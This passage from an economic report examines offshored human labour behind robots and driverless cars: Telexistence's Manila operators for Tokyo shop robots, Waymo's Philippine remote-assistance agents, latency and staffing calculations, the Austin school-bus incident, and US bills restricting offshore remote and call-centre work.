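| Rescuing shop robots | Manila | About $1.40–1.80, converted from monthly pay |
| Filming housework for Objectways | Chennai | Just over $2 per hour of video |
| Filming housework | Shandong, China | $3 |
| Filming housework for Micro1 | More than 50 countries | About $15 |
| Demonstrating movements for Tesla | United States | $48, advertised in 2024 |

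The conversion for Manila assumes 22 eight-hour days a month. An hour of video can take much more than an hour to make, so the Indian rate may be lower per hour of work than it looks. Micro1 pays about seven times as much as Objectways for what sounds like the same work, which suggests that the work has no standard price yet.

Wages seem to determine where developers get recordings. Rest of World reports that American companies have sent this work to developing countries because labour at home is expensive, while Chinese companies can collect huge amounts of data locally. Local governments in China have set up dozens of robot training centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026). *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) describes one in Beijing that covers 10,000 square metres and has full-size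 replicas of 16 settings. *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (Hu, 2026) reports that people who take such jobs include factory workers, stay-at-home mothers and a former delivery rider.

The retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of data over two years in the Chinese city of Suqian. The wages would come to about $30 million at the $3 an hour that Rest of World found in Shandong, or $480 million at Tesla's rate. JD.com says the project will eventually involve 100,000 of its own employees and 500,000 other people. If they shared the hours equally, each would film for about 17 hours in total, so the project would create far fewer than 600,000 jobs.

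Where a training video is filmed still matters, even though anyone can upload one. Many people in India eat from stainless steel plates, and a robot that learned its grip from videos of them could drop an American's ceramic plate or squeeze it too hard. Objectways therefore pays some Americans to film their own housework, although Indians would do it for much less. In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's terms, such mistakes are a cost of offshoring that can cancel out the savings on wages.

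### The robots in Tokyo's shops

Telexistence, a robotics company founded in Tokyo in 2017, was already planning to use foreign operators before its robots were in any shop. A 2019 brochure from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government described a future in which the company's robots staffed convenience stores and operators in several time zones kept the stores open around the clock. In September 2020, CNN described an early model whose "pilot" wore a headset and gloves that reproduced the feel of each product. A company representative said Telexistence could hire people overseas at lower cost, according to the extract in Super Punch (2024).

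Each of those early robots needed its own pilot to guide its movements whenever it worked. The model that went into shops from August 2022 only restocked drinks from the back room, but did so mostly by itself. NVIDIA, which supplies its computing hardware, reported at the launch that the robot could handle more than 98% of restocking automatically, with remote operators on standby.

Telexistence recruited those operators in Makati, Manila's financial district. In its 2023 advert, *VR Operator*, the company offered 15,000–16,000 pesos a month (about $270–290) and asked for experience such as call-centre work or technical support. The advert included the line "Stop applying for another boring BPO job." Besides rescuing robots, operators would watch stock levels, tell robots when to refill a shelf and report faults to the repair team.

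The advert calls the employer, Astro Robotics, "our local Philippines corporation", but Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) describes Astro as a Philippine start-up with an exclusive partnership. The work is offshored either way, but it is outsourced only if Astro is a separate company.

Rest of World visited the office for a report published in October 2025. About 60 young people monitored robots in more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores in Tokyo, 24 hours a day, according to the passage reproduced in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. When a robot dropped a can, a worker put on a headset and used joysticks to help recover it. Connection delay matters less here than it would for a moving car, because a robot that has dropped a can in a back room can wait for help.

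The robots needed help about 4% of the time, and the operators earned $250–315 a month, according to Slashdot's summary of the report, *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* (2025). Pay had hardly changed since the 2023 advert. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* adds that each operator looked after up to 50 robots and earned about as much as a call-centre agent. The headsets made some people vulnerable to "cybersickness", a kind of motion sickness.

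The robots may soon spread much further. In November 2026, Telexistence's *AIロボット「TX GHOST」を全国のファミリーマート店舗へ2027年1月から本格導入開始* (2026) announced that its current model, Ghost, would go into FamilyMart stores across Japan from January 2027. Together with a "smart shelf", it is supposed to cut a store's restocking work by about 70%. J-CAST ニュース's *ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で* (2026) reports that FamilyMart will install it in stores that want one, and that each robot can restock up to 1,800 bottles a day. CNN Indonesia's *Merepotkan Pegawai & Turis, Minimarket Jepang Pakai Robot AI Dikritik* (2026) reports criticism that the robots are a nuisance to staff and tourists.

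FamilyMart had about 16,000 stores when NVIDIA described the first robots, more than 50 times the number that the people in Makati were covering.

### How many operators the robots need

The number of operators depends on how many robots there are, how often they need help and how long each rescue takes:

**operators on duty = machines × interventions per machine-hour × minutes each ÷ 60 ÷ share of time an operator can be busy**

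The 4% has to be interpreted before it can be used in the formula. It probably means that about 4% of attempts to place a drink go wrong. If each robot instead needed help for 4% of every hour, or 2.4 minutes, 50 robots would need two hours of help per hour, which is more than one operator can give.

A busy store restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day, according to NVIDIA. At 4%, a robot that restocks 1,000 needs about 40 rescues, or 1.67 an hour over a full day. Suppose that a rescue takes one minute and that operators can be busy half the time. They need the slack because robots get stuck at random moments, and some would have to wait if every operator were always occupied. For 300 robots:

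**300 × 1.67 × 1 ÷ 60 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 17 operators on duty**

Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, since a week has 168 hours. Telexistence would need about 70 operators to keep 17 on duty, which is fairly close to the 60 or so in Makati. Each operator on duty would cover about 18 robots on average, so the figure of up to 50 robots per operator probably describes quiet periods.

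The next table keeps the other assumptions fixed and changes only the number of robots and how often they fail.

| Robots | Drinks that need a rescue | Operators on duty | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4% | 17 | 70 |
| 300 | 2% | 8 | 35 |
| 600 | 2% | 17 | 70 |
| 16,000 | 2% | 444 | 1,870 |
| 16,000 | 0.1% | 22 | 93 |

Halving the intervention rate halves the number of jobs unless the number of robots doubles. If the rate falls by a share d each year, the fleet must grow by d ÷ (1 − d) each year to keep the same number of people employed. A 20% fall requires 25% more robots, and a 90% fall requires ten times as many.

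Growth in the number of robots could outpace these improvements for some years. If all 16,000 FamilyMart stores had the robots, there would be more jobs than in the first row as long as more than about 0.075% of drinks needed an intervention. But Japan has only about 56,000 convenience stores, and once they all have robots, any further fall in the intervention rate will cut jobs unless robots spread to other kinds of work.

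The formula also overstates how many operators large fleets need, because big teams need proportionally fewer spare people. A common rule for staffing call centres is that spare capacity should grow with the square root of the workload. In the first row, rescues occupy 8.3 operators and another 8.3 are spare. Under this rule, with ten times as many robots, rescues would occupy 83 operators but only about 26 would need to be spare, so about 110 would be on duty instead of the 167 the formula gives.

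The number of jobs has grown so far. Astro had just over 30 employees in December 2023, and Rest of World found about 60 operators in 2025. The number of stores rose from just over 100 in mid-2023 to more than 300, so employment appears to have grown more slowly than the fleet, though the dates don't quite match. The published figures don't show robots needing help less often. At launch, fewer than 2% of drinks were supposed to need help, compared with the 4% reported three years later. Telexistence may have measured the two rates differently, or the launch figure may have been optimistic.

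### Training their replacements

Telexistence is openly trying to reduce the intervention rate and has partnered with Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up that builds general-purpose AI models for robots. In its announcement, Telexistence (2025) says it relied on remote operators because some of the robots' mistakes, such as drinks rolling over inside a shelf, were too unpredictable to fix with ordinary programming. It now gives Physical Intelligence recordings of those operators at work. The start-up trains a model on them, Telexistence installs it in its robots, and recordings of whatever still goes wrong go into the next round of training.

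The operators' rescues thus become training data for the software that may replace them. In September 2025, Telexistence also began taking orders for a "Motion Data Factory", a paid service that records robot movements for other companies and universities, with prices based on the number of hours and the difficulty of the task. Such a service can create work for operators even as shop robots need less help, though the recordings may also help other companies' robots work without people.

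Low pay gives Telexistence less reason to replace its remote workers with AI quickly. Even at $315 a month each, 60 workers cost only about $63 a month for each of 300 stores, so replacing them would hardly change the price of the service. Better AI would be worth much more to the company at 16,000 stores, where the same cost per store would add up to about $12 million a year and it would have to recruit and train thousands of people.

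Some people in the business expect operators to remain. Juan Paolo Villonco, the founder of Astro, says the robots allow physical labour to move offshore, which lowers costs and lets companies expand. Manish Agarwal of Humyn Labs, an Indian data company, told AFP that a welder in India "could be managing a welder-robot in Prague". If they are right, manual workers could do jobs in rich countries without emigrating, as Baldwin expects of office workers.

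This could happen at first and then stop. A robot that needs a pilot for every movement creates a full-time job, but few companies would buy a slow machine that also needs a full-time worker. As the AI improves, companies buy more robots and each needs less help. The number of operators can rise for years, as it would between the first and fourth rows of the table, and then fall almost to where it started. Villonco and the people who warn about replacement may be describing different stages of the same business.

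Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, said that workers had first lost their job to a machine and then become its "watcher". He still expects people and robots to keep working together. The operators' prospects would depend on how many watchers are needed.

The people who film their hands in India face a different risk from the operators. An operator has work for every hour that a robot runs, but a developer can reuse a film of someone folding a towel indefinitely. Developers will want recordings of new tasks and new places, but they have no reason to keep buying footage of the same task in the same setting. If Fern's doubts prove right and the method fails, they will stop buying footage even sooner.

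Robots seem unlikely to replace these people at their current workplaces any time soon. One home robot sells for $20,000, more than 18 years of Kirubakaran's wages, excluding repairs and electricity. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, considers filming uninformed workers exploitation. But she and Ravi Shankar, the head of Objectways, agree that robots would cost more than people in India. Shankar's Indian clients want robots for jobs they struggle to fill, such as tapping rubber trees.

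A robot could pay for itself much sooner in a rich country, where it would replace better-paid workers. If an American factory could one day sew and pack aprons with robots trained on Kirubakaran's movements, her employer might lose foreign orders even if it never bought a robot. Production would then return to the United States with very few of the jobs.

### Did any job leave Japan?

Villonco says that shops in Japan struggle to find people to stack shelves, and that those who are willing are expensive to hire. Fortune (2026) reports that Japan's working-age population is likely to shrink by nearly 15 million over the next two decades. It also cites a 2024 survey that found labour shortages are the main reason Japanese companies automate.

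A robot also takes over too little work in each store to replace a clerk. If a clerk needed seven seconds to shelve a drink, restocking 1,000 drinks a day would take just under two hours, and cutting that time by 70% would save about 80 minutes. Telexistence says staff can use the time for other tasks, such as promoting a shop's baked goods.

Across 300 stores, however, those 80 minutes add up to about 70 full-time jobs, which is close to the number of people watching the robots from Makati. If a clerk takes twice as long, the saving is 140 jobs. On these assumptions, the robots of 2025 removed little human work, and much of their effect was to move it to lower-paid workers in another country. They will remove more if the same operators can cover thousands of stores.

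So a task has left Japan, though probably without anyone there losing a job. In a country with plenty of applicants for shop work, the same robots and operators could leave some applicants without work. A University of Michigan professor quoted in Rest of World's report called the combination of automation and offshoring a "double whammy" for workers in rich countries.

In Japan, the people most likely to have lost out are migrants who would otherwise have been hired. The government has been cautious about admitting more foreign workers, and the robots reduce the pressure on it to do so. A Filipino who moved to Tokyo to stack drinks would earn at least the Japanese minimum wage and spend much of it there, while one who works in Makati, taking remote control of the robots when they fail, earns about $1.60 an hour.

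## Remote help for driverless vehicles

Unlike the shop robots in Tokyo, a driverless car cannot always wait for help. If it stops in a traffic lane, it blocks the road, and bad advice could lead it into danger. Even so, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has about half of its remote staff in the Philippines. They can work from so far away because they advise the cars rather than drive them. Waymo's American competitors keep similar staff in the United States, and even Waymo has only a few hundred people doing this work.

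### Driving, advising and watching

In remote driving, a person operates the vehicle from another location, while in remote assistance the software keeps driving and a person only advises it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the advice Aurora's staff give its driverless trucks to what a dispatcher tells a human driver. Monitoring means watching a vehicle without waiting for it to request help. Waymo says its agents do not monitor its vehicles, and it rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish.

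Suppose a Waymo car reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and stops. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's 2026 letter to the Senate describe what happens next:

1. The car's software sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. It keeps looking for the answer itself and usually finds it before anyone replies.
2. If it still needs help, the system assigns the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of question.
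3. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
4. The agent answers the question, tells the car which lane to use or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path.
5. The software checks the advice against what its sensors detect now, and can reject it. In one example that Waymo published, the car delayed taking a proposed path because a cyclist was about to cross it.
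6. The agent goes back to a pool to wait for a request from any other car. If the first car still cannot move, Waymo can send someone to drive it away.

On average, Waymo says, an answer arrives within "a matter of seconds".

Not everyone accepts that remote assistance differs from driving. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are safe together. The newsletter Changing Lanes describes the job as closer to air traffic control. An agent who proposes a path influences where the car goes, but no agent can brake for a child who runs into the road, so the work can tolerate delays that would make remote driving dangerous.

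### Waymo's agents in the Philippines

The Philippine operation drew wide attention in February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the main driverless-vehicle companies on 3 February to ask about their remote staff. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that some of its agents worked in the Philippines. SFist (2026) quotes him as saying, "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles." Markey objected that the agents might act on outdated information and that the arrangement could expose the cars to cyberattacks. Carter (2026), a Republican member of the House, also raised concerns and asked the transportation secretary to investigate.

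Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), released two weeks after the hearing, says that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. The company's letter adds that roughly half work in two Philippine cities and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Contractors oversee the Philippine agents under Waymo's supervision, so the work is outsourced as well as offshored. Agents there need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English.

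Waymo keeps its Event Response Team entirely in the United States. The team deals with collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked but hit a child, who suffered minor injuries. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that an agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

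Some tasks need a person at the scene. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a stopped Waymo and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

At 4.2 people per round-the-clock post, the ratio used earlier for the shop robots, staffing 70 posts takes about 290 people, some 150 of them in the Philippines. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, which would take about 5,000 full-time taxi drivers if each covered 800 miles in a 40-hour week. The remote staff in the Philippines would equal about 3% of that number, and all the remote staff about 6%.

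Blinder's doubt that anyone would deliver a taxi driver's services from a distance has held up fairly well, since most of the driving has gone to software and only a small remainder has gone abroad. Not every Waymo ride replaces a taxi ride, though, and the company also pays American mechanics, cleaners and depot staff.

Low wages may also help Waymo prepare for emergencies by making it easier to keep extra agents in reserve, as they did for the Indian call centres that promised fast answers to important clients. When San Francisco lost power in December 2025, many cars faced the same unusual conditions at once. If 1,000 cars each needed 30 seconds of help at the same moment, 70 agents would take about seven minutes to answer them all.

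### How far a car travels during the delay

Waymo's median latency is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. The distance that a car covers in that time is simply:

**distance = speed × delay**

A remote driver has to deal with the delay twice. The video is already old when it arrives, and the driver's command then takes time to reach the car. If the delay is the same in both directions, a car covers these distances before the command arrives, even if the driver reacts instantly:

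| Speed | US, one way (150 ms) | Philippines, one way (250 ms) | US, round trip (300 ms) | Philippines, round trip (500 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
| 10 mph | 0.7 m | 1.1 m | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 30 mph | 2.0 m | 3.4 m | 4.0 m | 6.7 m |
| 65 mph | 4.4 m | 7.3 m | 8.7 m | 14.5 m |

A car moving at 30 mph would travel 2.7 metres further before responding if its remote driver were in Manila rather than Michigan, which could carry it into a pedestrian crossing. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. If that figure refers to round-trip latency, remote driving over Waymo's connection would be risky even from Michigan.

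When a remote agent gives advice, the agent's thinking time matters far more than the network delay. If an exchange takes ten seconds, moving the agent to the Philippines adds a fifth of a second, or 2%. A car travelling at 30 mph would cover 134 metres in ten seconds, so its software has to avoid collisions by itself wherever the agent is. If the car has already stopped, the extra delay hardly matters unless the scene is changing quickly.

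Markey's office and Waymo also disagree about the cause of the delay. Waymo says that physical distance matters much less than the route data takes through the network, and notes that its two American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that latency is two-thirds higher overseas. Both are partly right. Light in a fibre-optic cable takes about 70 milliseconds to cover the 8,500 miles to the Philippines, which could explain most of the extra 100 milliseconds, and better equipment in Manila would not reduce that travel time. The other 150 milliseconds, which the American centres also have, have little to do with distance.

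### What seven companies told Markey

Markey's office published its report in March 2026, based on replies from seven companies. Waymo was the only one with remote staff overseas.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way latency | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst | No |
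| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | US team only, at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

The video delay from a Motional car to Las Vegas is longer than Waymo's median one-way delay to the Philippines. Requiring the work to be done in the United States would therefore not guarantee a fast connection. Motional's cars typically have a person on board, which makes a slow connection less risky.

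Tesla's staff can take control of a car only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and only after other options have failed. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car stuck beside the shoulder of a fast road. An agent in the American emergency team can move the car forward at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. In February, Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo's claim that it has no remote drivers is therefore fair for everyday operations, though its emergency staff have a little direct control.

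None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles need help. Waymo considers the number a trade secret, and it says the raw number of requests reveals little because the software resolves most of them before an agent replies. The second reason is weak, because Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the car's plan, which would exclude requests that had no effect on it.

With 70 agents on duty at all times, there are 11,760 hours of agent work a week for about 400,000 rides, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average. The true figure must be lower, since agents need slack between requests and also check whether cars are clean. If they spend half their time on requests, there are about 3.5 requests per ride when each takes 15 seconds, and less than one when each takes a minute. Either way, agents have too little time to be secretly driving the cars, as Nate's workers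 secretly did the shopping.

Waymo says its cars now need help less often per mile, but it gives no figures. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022, a share that has since fallen to about 6%. This drop shows that its software has improved at one type of problem, but the total number of sessions could still have risen. Motional trains the software on paths that its agents have reviewed, much as Telexistence learns from its operators' rescues.

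### The school bus in Austin

Markey's office used an incident in Texas to question the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came towards a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required other vehicles to stop.

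The Waymo stopped, and its software then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, but nobody was hurt.

The agent was in Novi, Michigan, but Markey's office asked in its report whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. Waymo's concession on foreign licences applies to its staff in the Philippines, so the agent probably had an American one. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause, because the bus was stationary with its lights flashing and several vehicles passed it before the agent replied.

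The incident is good evidence for Koopman's view that remote assistants affect safety. The car had acted correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer, which the software did not override. The incident also weakens the idea that keeping remote assistants in the United States is enough to prevent such mistakes.

A single mistake in Michigan does not show that agents in the Philippines are equally reliable, because it can't establish how often agents in either country make mistakes. Someone who grew up with American school buses may recognise one sooner. Waymo logs every session and scores its agents on accuracy, so it could compare its centres, but it has not published a comparison.

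Remote agents were not necessarily to blame for the other incidents in Austin either. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes before Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. The recall did not end the problem, and federal investigators are also examining an incident on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

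Markey's more serious warning was that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of cars. Waymo's agents cannot steer, and the company encrypts the connection and bans personal devices from the work floor. But the school-bus case suggests that an intruder could do some harm just by answering questions wrongly. An intruder in Michigan could do the same, so the security case for keeping the work in the United States depends on whether a foreign centre is easier to attack.

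### Why most companies kept the work at home

Offshoring may not be rare in this industry, even though Markey found that six of the seven companies avoid it, because some companies may have far more agents than others. May Mobility says it has a "relatively small number" of agents, most of whom work a day shift in one office, while Waymo runs thousands of cars day and night. The half of Waymo's agents who work offshore could easily outnumber the entire remote staff of some competitors, though the other companies did not publish their numbers.

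Larger companies can also save more by moving this work offshore. Suppose an agent in the Philippines costs $25 an hour less than one in the United States, an invented but plausible gap. Waymo would save about $7.7 million a year on 35 posts, or 37 cents a ride. A company with five posts would save at most $1.1 million a year, and would still have to find a contractor, train its staff and face senators' questions. In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's terms, political trouble is part of the cost of distance, and much of it is the same for five posts as for 35.

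Tesla has a technical reason to keep its remote staff onshore, because they sometimes drive the vehicles remotely. Aurora has retrained some of its former truck drivers as remote assistants, and Tesla prefers people with ride-hailing experience who know local road rules. Both companies therefore want some skills that a typical call-centre agent in Manila lacks.

The companies may also have presented their motives favourably, because they were replying to Senator Markey, who had just called overseas staff a safety risk. Tesla stressed that it was creating American jobs. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, so the companies largely decided for themselves where to base their staff, and they could reverse those decisions as their fleets grow. The jobs at these six companies had not gone abroad, so they do not show work returning to the United States.

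### Remote drivers and delivery robots

Companies that rely on remote driving have more reason to keep the driver near the car. In January 2024, the German company Vay began a commercial service in Las Vegas in which a person at a station miles away drives an empty car to the customer, who then takes the wheel (DW, *German firm starts remote-driving car service in Las Vegas*, 2024). Vay still needs one driver for each car it moves remotely, but doesn't have to pay that driver during the rental or to walk back to a depot.

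Vay offers its service abroad but hires drivers locally. In its August job advert, *Remote Driver (Truck)* (2026), the company seeks remote drivers in Las Vegas rather than in a low-wage country. It has also supplied remote drivers for Kodiak's autonomous trucks in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico, according to Vay (2025). DRIVEN Car Guide's *Are you ready for remote driving?* reports that Germany has since created a legal framework for remote driving, which gives Vay another rich country to expand in. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use real teleoperation for their robotaxis, according to Changing Lanes.

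Small delivery robots had operators abroad much earlier because the robots were slow. Kiwi Campus, a start-up co-founded by Colombians, delivered food to students in Berkeley, California, while operators in Bogotá watched the robots in real time (Moss, 2018). According to The Hustle's *Human-guided burrito bots raise questions about the future of robo-delivery*, the workers sent instructions every five to ten seconds, and such labour cost about $2 an hour. At their top speed of 1.5 mph, the robots took five seconds to travel 3.4 metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in a quarter of a second, so the operators had plenty of time to respond.

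These operators did much more of the work than Waymo's agents do. Their low pay also gave Kiwi a reason to put off better technology. The Hustle judged that paying them cost less than building an advanced laser sensor. Kiwi's AI created offshore jobs because it could not operate without human help, as did Presto's ordering system.

Coco Robotics, another delivery company, says it has moved beyond this stage. Its earlier robots relied on remote human drivers, but Coco 2, launched in February 2026, is supposed to drive itself, according to *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026). It can travel at up to 13 mph on streets and bike lanes, where a delay matters far more than it did for a Kiwi robot. Yet Coco's job advert for a *Head of Service Operations* describes teleoperators who "watch over every drive from pickup to dropoff". Such monitoring can take up a lot of paid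 time even if the operator never touches the controls.

Coco hopes to have each operator look after several robots. It has also switched operators between robots in different countries to reduce idle time, according to Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*. The company delivers in Helsinki as well as American cities, so one person could cover dinner in Finland and then lunch in Chicago. Sharing operators this way saves labour, so companies would have a reason to send the work across borders even if wages were the same everywhere.

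### Waymo since the hearing

In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to remove human supervisors from its service in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, according to Holt's *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August the company was deploying cars in 15 American cities, where they kept encountering situations they were not programmed to handle. The cars have now driven more than 200 million miles by themselves, according to EnergyTech's *Waymo's 200 Million Miles and More*.

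The figure of 70 agents predates most of this growth. As with the robots in Tokyo, the number of jobs now depends on the size of the fleet and how often it needs help. Expanding into new cities adds both cars and unfamiliar situations. Waymo expects the need for help to keep falling quickly and says it will adjust staffing to match.

The company also plans to keep a mix of local and international agents as it enters other countries. It is preparing a service in Singapore, which shares a time zone with the Philippines and is much closer to Manila than to Michigan.

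## Can law bring the work back?

California passed a law in September 2026 that will require people who drive autonomous vehicles remotely to work in the United States. An early draft also covered people who only advise the vehicles, which would have stopped Waymo from using its agents in the Philippines for its Californian cars. The final law probably does not cover those agents. Other American proposals would limit the use of foreign call centres, put a tax on payments for foreign services, or require the remote staff of driverless trucks to work in the country. These proposals would make offshore work more expensive or less convenient, but most would leave companies free to give the work to AI instead of to Americans.

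### California's law on remote drivers

State senator Dave Cortese wrote the bill, SB 1246, and the union SEIU California sponsored it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes the March version, which covered remote drivers, remote assistants and the technicians who go to stranded cars. All of them would have had to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. Companies would also have needed at least one remote driver or assistant for every three robotaxis.

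The staffing ratio would have created far more jobs than the location rule. Suppose a company runs 1,500 cars in California, about as many as stalled in San Francisco's power cut. At Waymo's ratio of one agent to 43 cars, it needs 35 agents on duty, or about 150 employees to cover every shift. At the staffing rule's ratio of one to three, it needs 500 agents on duty, or about 2,100 employees. The rule would have created these jobs by forbidding the company to save labour, and few of them would have moved from Manila.

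Both requirements were later dropped for remote assistants. By June, the bill defined the two jobs separately and counted people as remote drivers only if they steered, braked, accelerated or changed gear in real time (Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, 2026). The final version requires only remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). It became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028.

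If the final law keeps June's definitions, Waymo's agents in the Philippines would count as assistants because they cannot steer or brake. At the companies that answered Senator Markey, the staff who can move a vehicle directly already work in the United States, so the law would not bring any jobs back, but it would stop these companies from sending remote driving abroad later.

Other parts of the law are more likely to create local work. Companies must send a technician immediately after a crash or when emergency services ask for one. Cortese argued for the bill largely by citing such emergencies. During the power cut, some responders reportedly waited up to 53 minutes to reach a company by phone, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. Towing a car can't be done remotely, so these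 jobs would be in California whatever the law required of remote staff.

Congress could still override the state. The SELF DRIVE Act is a bill that would set national rules for autonomous vehicles, and the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee examined would displace state laws on the subject.

### Driverless trucks

A federal bill, the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), would go further than California's law, but only for trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles. The House transportation committee approved the five-year, $580 billion transport bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. The full House had not yet voted on it in June, when Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) described its contents in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*.

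The bill would require remote drivers, and people who stand ready to take over from the software, to be in the United States and hold the right licence for the vehicle. Dispatchers of driverless trucks would also have to be in the country. Remote assistants would be covered only if they perform part of the driving task, so staff who just give advice may again fall outside the rule.

Time spent monitoring a truck would count as driving time, which federal law limits for truckers. A committee would also advise on how many trucks one person can safely oversee. Like California's abandoned ratio, a limit on trucks per person could affect the number of jobs more than the location rule would. Aurora's remote staff are already in the country, so the location rule would not require it to move any jobs.

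Britain has considered a similar restriction. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, recommended prohibiting remote driving from abroad until international agreements made it possible to enforce British law against the driver. The recommendation did not cover remote assistance.

### The FCC's plan for call centres

The Philippines is most worried about a call-centre proposal from the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone, internet and television companies. The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, wants these companies to stop using foreign call centres. "It is time for this offshoring to end," he wrote in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026). In March 2026, the commission voted unanimously to ask for comments on a set of rules, which were still a proposal in early December.

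The draft published by the FCC (2026) would require telephone, cable and satellite-television companies to:

- keep the share of calls handled abroad below a cap. The draft leaves the number blank, but asks whether 30% would be right;
- tell customers at the start of a call that the person helping them is abroad;
- transfer the call to the United States on request, with no longer a wait than for a direct call;
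- have staff in the United States handle passwords, social security numbers, and bank and card details;
- make sure that foreign staff speak and write "American Standard English";
- use no staff in countries that the government lists as foreign adversaries.

The rules would also cover internet service from the same companies, and would apply to contractors as well as their own staff. They would not cover banks, airlines or shops, but the FCC asks whether it could extend them to other businesses that use American phone numbers.

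The right to a transfer could move more work than the cap. Suppose a company handles 80 of every 100 calls abroad. A 30% cap would move 50 of them. The transfer rule would move as many if 62.5% of the customers who reached a foreign agent asked for an American. That many might ask, because the suggested script offers them the transfer directly.

### Two bills in Congress

The Keep Call Centers in America Act would cover more industries. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced it in July 2025. Employers above a certain size would have to notify the Department of Labor 120 days before moving a call centre abroad. The department would publish a list of companies that had done so. Listed companies would be barred from new federal grants and guaranteed loans for up to five years. Customers would have the right to know where an agent is and to ask for one in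 the United States.

The bill penalizes new moves abroad, so a company that has had work done in Manila since 2003 would not be listed for keeping it there. This makes the bill better suited to keeping existing American jobs than to bringing back those already moved abroad. Only its transfer right would affect work already abroad.

Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, introduced the HIRE Act in September 2025. It would put a 25% tax on payments to foreign persons, including companies, for labour or services that benefit consumers in the United States "directly or indirectly". Companies could not deduct these payments from their taxable profits. The revenue would pay for training American workers. The wording is broad enough to cover programmers and back offices as well as call centres, and perhaps labellers in Nairobi who help train a chatbot that Americans use.

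A 25% tax is small compared with the wage gap. In the earlier example, a case costs $2 abroad and $8 at home. The tax raises the foreign cost to $2.50. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting the cost of the American case lowers it to $6.32 after tax, while the company bears the full $2.50 for the foreign one. The foreign case would still cost about 40% as much as the American one.

Both bills will lapse if Congress has not passed them when its term ends on 3 January 2027, as will H.R. 8870.

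### Reasons to require the work at home

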